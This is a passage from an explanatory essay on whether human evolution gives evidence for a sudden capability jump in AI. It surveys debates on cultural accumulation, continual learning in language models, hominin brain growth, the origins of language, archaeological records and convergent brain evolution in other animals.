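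Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.26 billion updates in the time that natural selection takes one step. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of this learning, about 126,000 updates survive for each genetic step. Pope rounds this to 100,000. In general, the ratio *R* is

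R = u × T × f × v

where *u* is the number of updates a second, *T* is the length of a generation in seconds, *f* is the share of learning that culture preserves, and *v* is the value of one brain update compared with one genetic step. Pope in effect sets *v* at 1, which he considers cautious because the brain is probably a better learner than evolution. The length of a generation is roughly known. The other three inputs are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each of them.

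| Assumption | Speed of culture relative to genetic evolution |
|---|---|
| Pope's inputs | 126,000 |
| Ten updates a second | 631,000 |
| A generation of 30 years | 189,000 |
| Culture preserves one part in a million | 1,260 |
| One genetic step is worth 1,000 brain updates | 126 |
| Both of the last two | 1.3 |

The value of a genetic step is the hardest input to defend. In one generation, natural selection acts on many genes across a whole population, so the step may be worth far more than one update in one brain. Many brain updates also repeat what every other brain learns, such as how to walk. Pope's figure of 100,000 is therefore very uncertain. But even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still be over a hundred times faster than genes, so the conclusion that culture can change faster than genes is fairly secure.

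The calculation gives the speed at which culture advances once it is working, but it cannot show how suddenly culture began. If the share of learning that was preserved rose slowly over a million years, progress would also have sped up slowly. Pope believes that individual brains improved smoothly, and that this mattered little until knowledge could accumulate. On his account, humans' collective knowledge began to grow faster without a jump in individual intelligence.

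AI developers put most of their compute into training one large model, whereas evolution did the equivalent of training millions of small models and deleting them before each slight change to the design. Each new AI model usually starts from scratch, but it also uses much more compute than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much as the newest. Even perfect reuse of their training would therefore add very little compared with the gain that Pope attributes to culture.

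Pope concludes that if we understand why human progress accelerated, and the cause is absent from AI development, we should not use human evolution to forecast AI at all.

### Do other animals pass on what they learn?

Kulveit (2023) disputes the first condition in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Many animals pass on information without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams that earlier generations built. Mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same, make up about 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey's cortex. Kulveit takes this to suggest that monkeys have plenty of capacity to learn by imitation. If passing on more learning offered such an easy gain, it is odd that only humans took it.

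Pope's formula would give the same ratio of 126,000 for a species of monkey that preserved one part in 10,000 of its learning, yet no monkeys have built a civilisation. Something besides the share of learning preserved must matter.

A comment under Pope's essay offers a possible answer, which is that what matters is whether each generation passes on more than the previous one did. If young birds can learn at most 20 skills from their parents, every generation may invent ten more, but the next will still start with 20. Pope gives much the same answer to Kulveit, arguing that other animals' channels are already full and so provide only a fixed advantage. Kulveit doubts that they are full, and thinks it more likely that the disadvantages of passing on more would have outweighed the benefits for other animals.

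This amendment saves Pope's main idea but does not explain the crucial event, the removal of the limit in humans. Kulveit's candidate explanations include symbolic language and the start of evolution among ideas themselves. He compares language to a modem, which lets an old telephone wire carry far more data without changing the wire. He also imagines a world in which repeating exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that makes the speaker much fitter. An animal there could have ample capacity for learning and gain nothing until it came across the right string. If human culture began similarly, with one discovery that led to many others, the human case would again suggest that large jumps are possible.

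Kulveit is sceptical of all strong conclusions from human evolution, whether for or against such a jump in AI, because nobody knows which candidate is right.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, objects to Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he imagines a history in which humans built civilisation through steady improvement over millions of years. He argues that people would surely have taken that as a reason to expect steady progress in AI, so the actual history must be at least weak evidence for sudden progress. Pope replies that the loss of learning at death made a rapid human advance nearly certain, whether or not learning systems in general tend to advance suddenly.

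Pope's reply implies a *q* close to 1 in Christiano's limit, so the human case hardly changes the odds. Kulveit's doubts are a reason to set *q* lower. If it is 0.8, someone who started at 50% on a general tendency to sudden advances could rise to at most 56%. On these figures the human case is some evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but it is weak, as Pope says. They would disagree much more if Pope's explanation had only, say, a one in ten chance of being correct.

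### Byrnes on selection and accumulation

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks Pope has explained only one of the three things progress requires. People have to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models can take in human ideas very quickly, which accounts for the sharing of ideas. But an AI that could do all three might go arbitrarily far beyond existing knowledge, as humans did.

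Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. They can do this because they have a sense of which ideas are plausible, and that sense improves with practice. AI could already verify mathematics reliably with proof checkers such as Lean, but no such checker exists for military strategy or running a business. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that public models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. They could build on selected ideas only during training or within the context window, the limited text a model can take into account at once.

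The mathematical results of 2026, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, narrow this gap by showing that AI can sustain a search well beyond existing results. It is still unclear whether the models kept anything they had learned once the work was finished.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) tries to bring together the arguments of Pope, Kulveit and Byrnes using the idea of "optimization slack", which is how much a system can learn before the process that shapes it corrects it. Evolution gave brains a lifetime of slack. A model that receives feedback on every answer has little, and one that rewrites its own training would have a great deal. A commenter replies that this does not settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's side also worries about what people would do with a small amount of slack. The idea is still useful because it shifts attention from how humans evolved to how developers train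 AI, which they can change.

### What Pope concedes

Pope does not rule out very rapid progress in AI, and he identifies two ways it could happen. AI could contribute to AI research, in which case progress would speed up sharply around the time its contributions exceed those of people. AI could also gather its own new training data, for instance by running biological experiments in quick succession and learning from the results.

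Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly release a learning process that is orders of magnitude faster than the one before. He also thinks researchers can study both in existing systems. Mowshowitz disagrees about the speed, arguing that many copies of an AI that matched a human researcher could run at once and think much faster than a person, which might well speed up research by orders of magnitude. He adds that AI systems improving the training of other AI systems would closely resemble humans teaching humans, the process that Pope says caused the human advance.

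Byrnes, commenting on Pope's essay, proposes a third route, in which someone gets language models to keep learning on their own, as AlphaZero did when it became superhuman at board games within days. According to a reply, this would be sudden only if training data ran short, nobody found even a mediocre way to do this for years, and someone then found an excellent one. Developers might in effect scale up a hundredfold in a short time. If mediocre methods came first, progress would be more gradual.

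All of these routes depend on facts about AI research, such as how much of it AI can do and how quickly experiments run. Someone who accepts Pope's argument can therefore still expect a dramatic speed-up in AI.

### Does AI have a similar bottleneck?

Kulveit also questions Pope's claim that AI wastes little of its learning. If a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat window, the model no longer has that information. This resembles, on a small scale, the way an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

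Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as building on past knowledge bit by bit while learning new things, and reports that many researchers regard its absence as a major roadblock. In the human brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex adjusts its connections slowly. A neural network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so new learning can overwrite old.

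*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with amnesia who cannot form new long-term memories. A model's weights hold what it learned in training, and its context window can hold hundreds of pages, but nothing carries information from the window into the weights. If a million users each teach a model something useful, each lesson is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a possible alternative in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expects that within a decade or two, billions of human-like intelligences will run on servers and be able to copy and merge everything they learn. Humans cannot share knowledge as efficiently, because a teacher cannot copy a skill directly into a student's brain.

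In 2026 the main disagreement was over whether better notes would be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that they may help a great deal. A model can write what it has learned to a file and read it in a later session, or summarise a long conversation and carry on from the summary. Models vary in how well they use such notes. In the author's experience, Claude ignored an irrelevant note, while Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up. The essay predicts that such memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

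Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* that some ideas lie so far outside what a model has learned that no amount of context will let it reach them. He thinks a model cannot acquire continual learning by imitating people, because continual learning consists of changing oneself over time. It would have to come from code that keeps gathering data and updating the weights. He leaves open whether such a system could work with language models. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more optimistic and suggests, based on recent research, that continual learning may be closer than most people assume.

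This work makes Pope's claim that AI has no large store of wasted learning less secure than it looked in 2023, but it does not show how much ability a solution would release. Much of what users tell a model may be trivial, private or already in its training data, and developers can train later models on records of earlier use. The human case also differs because natural selection could not act on the future benefits of culture, whereas AI developers know about this bottleneck and want to remove it. They are already adding longer context windows, notes and summaries, each of which recovers part of the lost learning. If these partial remedies keep improving, Christiano's argument applies and the gains should arrive gradually. A sudden gain is more likely if notes are a poor substitute for changing the model's weights and a reliable way of changing them arrives all at once.

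## Whether the human mind arose by a jump

Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about what human evolution implies for AI, but both sides usually assume that humans pulled ahead of the other apes quickly. This claim could refer to the growth of the brain, the abilities the brain made possible, or what people achieved with those abilities. Brains grew over millions of years, while farming, writing and spaceflight all appeared in roughly the last 13,000. Abilities are the hardest of the three to date because they leave only indirect traces.

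### Brain size

Hominins are humans and the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres, and *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age. Researchers disagree about whether this fourfold increase was gradual or came in short bursts with little change in between.

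In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) gathered brain volumes for 285 fossil hominins. The fossils' ages, body weights and family relationships are uncertain, so the team built 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values and paired them with 1,000 plausible family trees. Their statistical model estimated the effect of time on brain size in two comparisons, one between species that lived at different times and one between earlier and later members of the same species. If brains had grown only when new species formed, only the first comparison would have shown an increase.

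They found the reverse. After allowing for body mass, later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members, but brain size showed no significant trend over time between species. The number of times a lineage had split did not help predict its brain size either. The increase within species was slow in early hominins such as *Australopithecus africanus* and fastest in Neanderthals, so the increase sped up without an obvious jump. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found that hominin brains grew at an accelerating rate relative to body size.

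Feedback between brains and culture could explain the acceleration without a new brain architecture. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes a loop in which better foraging provided a richer diet, which fed a larger brain, which made more complex foraging possible.

Body mass is the weakest part of the data. Of the 285 fossils, 184 had no body-mass estimate, so Püschel and colleagues gave them values drawn at random from comparable fossils. This would tend to hide any link between brain and body size within a species. The result did not change substantially when they filled the gaps another way or tried many other assumptions.

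In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) finds that brain size rose less smoothly. He averaged the brain sizes of 233 skulls from 14 earlier studies over intervals of 100,000 years. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until about 700,000 years ago and then rose again until about 10,000 years ago. He did not adjust for body size or separate the species, so part of each rise could come from larger species replacing smaller ones.

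Even these bursts were slow, lasting about 500,000 and 690,000 years, or 20,000 and 28,000 generations of 25 years. Gingerich's average rate over the whole record would add about 0.01 millilitres per generation to a one-litre brain. He also estimates that brain size typically shifted by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, but these shifts mostly cancelled out. If they had all gone in the same direction, the full increase would have taken about 90 generations instead of 127,600.

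The fossil record is too coarse to rule out brief spurts. Gingerich chose intervals of 100,000 years because fossil ages are typically no more precise than that, and five of his 33 intervals contain no skull. A spurt lasting a few hundred generations could fit inside one interval, and the record would not show how fast it was. But a single spurt could not explain growth that continued through six or eight intervals in a row.

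### Neurons, connections and genes

Size is an imperfect guide to what a brain can do. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 millilitres, close to a great ape's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with making sophisticated tools. Either its brain had a better layout than an ape's, or the species had inherited a toolmaking tradition that it could maintain without a large brain.

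The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Her group's *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. Humans stand out in their total number of neurons, which is about three times that of gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that human ancestors may have overcome an energy limit that still holds back the other apes.

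These counts are good evidence that the human cortex is not unusually large for a primate with so many neurons. They are weaker evidence that the architecture stayed the same, because two circuits with the same number of parts can be wired differently. In rhesus monkeys, working memory seems to occupy most of the side of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that in humans working memory has shifted towards the back of that area, leaving room for other functions, while the region at the very front has grown enormously and seems to handle more abstract links. But the paper still describes prefrontal functions as a continuum from monkeys to humans.

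Fossils suggest that the brain's layout changed in more than one step. Key reports that new features of the frontal lobe appeared only after 1.7 million years ago, in *Homo erectus*, and that features like those of modern humans followed in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 770,000 to 130,000 years ago. Skulls preserve only the brain's outer shape, so they cannot show whether information began to flow along new routes. Key also describes an experiment in which people who learned to make stone tools developed structural changes in the tissue between two regions of the cortex. Some of the distinctive wiring of adult humans may therefore result from culture.

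Genetic research has identified several ways to make a larger cortex. Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells, which multiply before they turn into neurons. The *NOTCH2NL* genes arose as partial copies of an older gene, and humans have four that no other species has. According to *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* (Egyes and Gokhman, 2026), these genes make progenitors renew themselves for longer. One extra round of doubling would produce twice as many neurons, and fewer than two would produce three times as many. The human neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, is about three times the size of the chimpanzee neocortex, according to *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*.

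This supports Yudkowsky's premise that a small genetic change can greatly affect a brain, but here the change affects the number of cells. Another human gene, *SRGAP2C*, makes synapses, the contacts between neurons, mature more slowly and increases their density. That alters the connections without obviously creating a new route for information.

The genes did not all appear at once, either. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* dates *ARHGAP11B*, which increases the number of progenitor cells, to about five million years ago, some three million years before most of the cortex's growth. Real and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, conclude that the *NOTCH2NL* family probably also expanded separately in chimpanzees and gorillas, but neither ape developed a human-sized brain. Such a gene may have made later growth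 possible without causing growth when it first appeared. Egyes and Gokhman say the genetic changes behind the larger cortex are still poorly understood.

### A difference in kind or in capacity

Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) disagree in *Darwin's mistake*, arguing that humans are far better than other animals at reasoning about relations between relations. For example, matching is a relation between two socks, and a person can also see that a pair of socks is like a pair of gloves because each pair matches. Penn and colleagues compare this ability to a physical symbol system, in which the same symbols can take different roles according to rules, as "dog" and "cat" do in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". In their view, the gap affects nearly every area of thought, and language or culture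 alone cannot explain it.

Their theory could involve a change of architecture, since a new way of representing relations would count as one. It would fit the reflective architecture that Barron and colleagues attribute to humans, although reasoning about relations and representing one's own flow of control are different abilities. But comparing living species cannot show when the difference arose or how quickly. Suddendorf (2008) replies in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* that there appears to be a discontinuity because all our closest relatives are extinct.

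Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, propose that humans have a greater capacity than other animals to store information and pass it between the brain's systems, probably because the human cortex has more neurons packed more densely. Other researchers have attributed human intelligence to a single special ability, usually the one they study, such as language, recursion, symbolic geometry, imitation or the understanding of other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi reject this approach because each of these explanations leaves the other human advantages unexplained.

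They predict that other animals should have some success on tests of abilities supposedly unique to humans but do worse than humans on basic tests of memory and learning, and that a small increase in capacity should sometimes bring a large change in behaviour. They cite an experiment with a puzzle box that opened in stages. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions by watching others, but only the three- and four-year-old children managed the three-stage solution.

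*Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, shows how a gradual improvement could look like a difference in kind. An animal has to hold four items in memory to discover that an unfamiliar sequence repeats as ABAB. Raising its capacity from two items to three isn't enough, but raising it from three to four makes the discovery possible. Its test score would jump even though both increases in memory were the same size.

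The capacity theory is hard to refute because a supporter could attribute almost any failure to the animal's limited capacity. Critics, in turn, could explain almost any success as a shortcut. An experiment to distinguish between the theories would therefore have to vary the memory load and the type of relation independently.

In one task, a chimpanzee might see a small cup inside a large one and choose between a ball inside a box and a ball beside a box. Everything would stay in view and the objects would change from trial to trial, so the chimpanzee would have to match relations but remember little. In another task, it would have to remember a long row of objects, which requires no higher-order relation. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the chimpanzee's memory limit should predict how many relations it can combine, it should pass the first task after suitable training, and people distracted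 by counting backwards should start to show the same pattern of errors as apes. If Penn and colleagues are right, the chimpanzee should keep failing the first task however little it has to remember, and distraction should make people less accurate without giving them an ape's pattern of errors.

The training matters because adult humans have had years of practice. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might show more advanced relational thought if they first had the experiences that lead to it in children. Nobody yet knows what those experiences are, so an animal's failure would be harder to interpret than its success.

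### A single mutation for language

The boldest case for a jump concerns language. In *Why Only Us* (2016), the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue that the core of grammar is one operation, Merge, which combines two items into a unit that can be combined with others. Merge can join "the" and "dog", then join the result to "barked", and so on without limit. They think Merge has no partial form, that only modern humans have it, and that it came from one mutation. They also argue there was too little time for several mutations to spread before people left Africa.

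de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, grant these assumptions and test the argument about time. They allow for a breeding population of at most about 15,000 and a window of about 100,000 years. For one large mutation to have produced language, it first had to occur and then had to spread to everyone. Let *s* be the gain in fitness, so that a carrier with *s* = 1 has on average twice as many offspring as other people. Their model gives

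share of helpful mutations with a gain of at least *s* = e^(−30s)

chance that one carrier's mutation spreads to everyone ≈ 1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

| Gain in fitness | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 100% | About 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation with a huge benefit would spread easily, but it would almost never occur. Even if each of 15,000 people in each of 4,000 generations carried a new helpful mutation, the chance that any of those 60 million mutations doubled fitness would be about 1 in 180,000. Several smaller mutations can spread at once, so the short window is less of an obstacle than Berwick and Chomsky think. By these formulas, the average successful mutation adds about 6.5% to fitness, so about 16 of them add up to a doubling. Most of de Boer and colleagues' simulations included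 at least one fairly large step, a gain of 10% to 40%.

The number 30 in the first formula is the least certain part of the calculation. De Boer and colleagues based it on a small set of data from viruses, because nobody has comparable data for humans. The best fits were between 37 and 53, but they chose 30 so as not to underestimate the chance of large mutations. If helpful mutations in humans typically had ten times the effect this formula assumes, about 5% of them would double fitness and the argument would fail.

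The calculation also leaves open a more modest version of the single-mutation theory. If Merge gave its first carriers an advantage of only 10%, it could plausibly have arisen from a single mutation, and most of its benefits could have come much later. Language would then be a change in potential of the kind that Barron and colleagues describe, started by a new operation. Berwick and Chomsky could keep the single mutation but would have to give up the enormous immediate advantage. This version is harder to defend if the early benefit came from communication, which would have been of little use to the first speaker.

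### Stone tools and the "human revolution"

Archaeologists once had a strong reason to expect a late genetic change, because cave art, ornaments and new tools became common in Europe about 45,000 years ago, apparently all at once. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* describes the archaeologist Richard Klein's view that a single genetic change gave rise to modern human culture. It also discusses whether such genetic changes caused cultural innovation or resulted from it.

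The case for one sudden revolution has since weakened. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, report growing evidence that *Homo sapiens* developed through several steps and in several groups. De Boer and colleagues cite archaeological work that counts against a recent "great leap forward", beginning with McBrearty and Brooks's *The revolution that wasn't* (2000).

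Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, list 103 cultural traits and the date each became established. The behaviours in the supposed revolution began at different times. People were selecting pigments 500,000 years ago, wearing natural objects as ornaments 140,000 years ago, burying their dead 120,000 years ago and engraving abstract designs 110,000 years ago. Bows and arrows date from 65,000 years ago, and paintings of recognisable subjects from 45,000 years ago. The table shows the number of traits in each of their periods.

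| Years ago | New traits | Traits per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 2.8 million | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 to 2 million | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 million to 600,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 600,000 to 400,000 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 to 300,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 300,000 to 200,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 | 50 |
| The last 50,000 | 27 | 54 |

The rate rose after 600,000 years ago and again after 100,000 years ago, which looks more like a speed-up in stages than a single jump. The exact figures depend on which traits the researchers chose and how finely they divided them. For example, eight of the last 27 traits are ways of making images. Older objects have also had longer to decay, but Colagè and d'Errico cite a study that concluded the rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was real and not just a result of better preservation. They also cite research showing that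 some present-day foragers leave few lasting traces of symbolic behaviour, so a lack of ornaments at an old site is weak evidence about what its inhabitants could do.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, looked for the point at which tools became too complex for people to reinvent without cumulative culture. They counted the steps needed to make each type of tool and compared the totals with a baseline from ape technology and from experiments that included untrained toolmakers and random flaking. Tools made 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago took 1 to 6 steps, within the baseline, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Tools made from then until 600,000 years ago took 4 to 7 steps, slightly above the baseline, and later tools took 5 to 18.

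Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Their ranges of tool complexity do not establish a jump at that date, because the last range covers all the tools made since. A blade from Finland that took 19 steps, cited as an example in Scientific American, is only about 10,000 years old. A steady rise in complexity over the whole period could have produced the same range.

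The timing also depends on the measure. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* examines how deeply the steps nest inside one another, as when a toolmaker prepares an edge to strike a better flake. Acheulean toolmaking, which produced hand-axes from about 1.75 million years ago, had deeper nesting than the earlier Oldowan style. By this measure, a clear rise came more than a million years before the one Paige and Perreault emphasise.

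Archaeological dates are also mostly minimum ages. The oldest known flaked stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, but Key, working from the spacing of known sites, estimates that hominins began making them about 3.9 million years ago. Evidence for fire use is uncertain between 1.5 and 1 million years ago and secure by 780,000 years ago. These gaps are longer than the whole history of *Homo sapiens*, so it is often unknown whether a change in the brain came before or after a change in behaviour. A late rewiring of the kind Richard Klein proposed could have happened without leaving a mark on the skull, but it is no longer needed to explain the archaeological record.

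### How slow changes in brains can produce fast changes in achievement

A small improvement in learning can have a very large effect once people build on what they inherit. Ngo's calculation about copying assumed that each generation invents the same number of skills however much it already knows. Suppose instead that each generation invents ten skills from scratch and also adds 5% to its existing stock by improving or combining old skills. If the next generation copies a share *p* of the total, the number of skills *K* that it inherits is

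K(next) = p × (1.05 × K + 10)

| Share copied | What happens to the stock of skills |
|---|---|
| 90% | Levels off at 164 |
| 92% | Levels off at 271 |
| 94% | Levels off at 723 |
| 96% | Keeps growing, eventually doubling every 87 generations |
| 98% | Keeps growing, eventually doubling every 24 generations |

Copying improves by two percentage points in each row. Every culture reaches a limit until copying passes about 95%. An archaeologist would find a long period of little change followed by rapid growth, even though the toolmakers' brains had improved steadily and kept the same architecture. The numbers are invented, and real growth would eventually reach other limits, but the threshold exists whenever new knowledge depends on old knowledge. Pope's account of culture relies on a similar effect.

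Achievement can also speed up without any change in brains. In *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bentley and O'Brien (2012) discuss evidence that growing populations may explain some of the major shifts in prehistory. More people make more inventions, and each invention has more chances to spread. World population rose from perhaps six million before farming to almost seven billion in 2012, while brain size hardly changed.

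Writing is a clear example of an achievement that came long after the ability it required. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* measured how much information the mark sequences of early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe could have carried. The marks had about the same capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared some 35,000 years later. The measure is an upper limit, so it does not show that the marks carried that much meaning or worked as writing. But it suggests that their makers already had enough mental capacity for a system of that complexity, and that something else delayed writing.

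A rapid rise in achievement is therefore weak evidence of a new architecture, because a gradual increase in capacity or a larger population could also have produced it. It isn't evidence against one either, since a change in the brain may have allowed copying to cross the threshold. Stronger evidence would be a change in the brain's organisation followed closely by new behaviour in populations of different sizes. The known dates do not fit that pattern well. The frontal lobe began to change after 1.7 million years ago, but by Paige and Perreault's measure, stone tools stayed close to the baseline for about another million years.

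## Whether the pattern repeats in separate animal lineages

Even if human ancestry shows a clear jump, it provides little more than a single case, because each architecture built on the one before. A change that happened once might reflect a general tendency of nervous systems or an accident in one lineage. An accident is a less likely explanation if several lineages that split before the change independently reached a similar organisation.

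The table takes its dates for several animals from Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). It takes its classification of brains from Barron and colleagues, who call a brain recurrent if information circulates in loops and laminated if several looping systems work in parallel.

| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | Architecture | Relation to the human case |
|---|---|---|---|
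| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Laminated | Inherited the same mammalian design |
| Crows | About 300 million years ago | Laminated | Similar circuits that develop differently |
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Laminated | Probably a separate origin |
| Insects | At least 560 million years ago | Recurrent | Possibly a separate origin of loops |

### Birds and mammals

Without earlier training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Crows lack the layered neocortex that makes up most of the mammalian pallium (the upper part of the forebrain), but the sensory circuits of birds and mammals are much alike. In both, one set of neurons receives signals from the thalamus (a relay deeper in the brain), a second set integrates them, and a third sends the result to other regions.

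Biologists have long disputed whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (Suzuki and Hirata, 2014) reports that some chicken neurons use counterparts of the genes that mark particular layers of the mammalian neocortex, which suggests inheritance.

Three studies published in *Science* in 2025 re-examined the question. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared how the circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. The researchers injected chick embryos at three stages of development with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, then looked at where the labelled neurons ended up. In the chick's main visual circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus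 form first, whereas in the mouse other neurons form before them and the integrating neurons form last. The chick circuit also grows from a different part of the embryonic brain, one that in mammals mostly produces part of the amygdala and a region of cortex involved in smell. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mammalian order and another that develops like the chick's.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately. Marco Grillo, a member of the team, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The conclusion depends on inherited circuits continuing to develop in the same place and order. If development can change while the adult circuit stays the same, birds and mammals could still have inherited their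 circuits from a common ancestor.

The other two studies give more mixed evidence. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons are similar in the hippocampal region but have diverged elsewhere in the pallium. The remaining study compared enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. Its title, listed in the blog post *mammals and birds took different paths* (2025), refers to similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits partly from cell types they both inherited.

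This is good evidence that evolution can reach the same circuit by different routes, but not that the laminated architecture originated twice. Barron and colleagues attribute that architecture to vertebrates in general, so the common ancestor of birds and mammals probably had it. The two groups also seem to have added neurons in different ways. Intermediate progenitor cells help the mammalian neocortex grow, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear counterpart to them in the chick.

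Embryos of living animals cannot show how fast these circuits evolved. The two lineages separated about 320 million years ago, and either circuit could have taken most of that time to evolve or only a small part of it.

### Octopuses and insects

Octopuses are the strongest test of whether an advanced architecture can evolve more than once, because their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools, remember what they learn and communicate visually. If Barron and colleagues are right to classify their brains as laminated, this architecture evolved at least twice from an ancestor that had nothing like it. But the classification is less certain for octopuses than for vertebrates, because the worked examples of lamination come from vertebrates.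 We don't know how quickly the change happened, because soft brains leave almost no fossils.

Insects and nematodes descend from the same worm-like ancestor as vertebrates, but information flows mostly one way through a nematode's brain, with few loops. If the ancestor's brain was similar, insects and vertebrates gained their loops separately. But nematodes might instead have lost most of their loops as they evolved small, simple bodies, and insects and vertebrates could then have inherited theirs from the ancestor.

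Insects also show that similar abilities can come from different architectures, so an animal's cleverness is a poor guide to how its brain is organised. They can learn simple abstract relationships, although a honeybee has just under a million neurons and no layered brain. A honeybee has about ten times as many neurons as a fruit fly but the same general architecture, so the number of neurons and their organisation can vary independently.

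### What repeated origins can establish

When an organisation evolves repeatedly, it must be reachable from more than one starting point and useful enough for natural selection to keep. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, show how a second origin changes the estimate of how unlikely a transition is. If it occurs at random after an average wait of *β* years, the chance of at least one more origin in a further *t* years is

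1 − e^(−t/β)

Over 500 million years, the chance of a second origin is 39% if the average wait is a billion years, 5% if it is 10 billion, and 0.05% if it is a trillion. A second origin is therefore strong evidence against an extremely long wait. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have originated more than 40 times, so it cannot be very improbable.

The calculation assumes that the origins are independent, but separate lineages can share advantages inherited from a common ancestor. Humans, octopuses and flies have very different eyes, but all use opsin proteins and a control gene called *PAX6*, which their common ancestor already had. Complex brains may similarly depend on some inherited feature that evolved only once. The choice of animals can also bias the calculation. Researchers study crows and octopuses because they are clever, but a fair count would include the far more numerous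 lineages whose nervous systems stayed simple.

Repetition also doesn't show whether the change was abrupt. One lineage could have acquired loops in a few thousand generations and another over 100 million years, and their living descendants might look equally advanced. The number of origins is evidence of how easily a design evolves, but only dated intermediate forms could show how quickly it evolved.

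### Observer selection

No other living animal has matched human intelligence, so there is no second origin to study. The human case is also subject to observer selection, a bias that arises because observers can only look back on histories that produced them.

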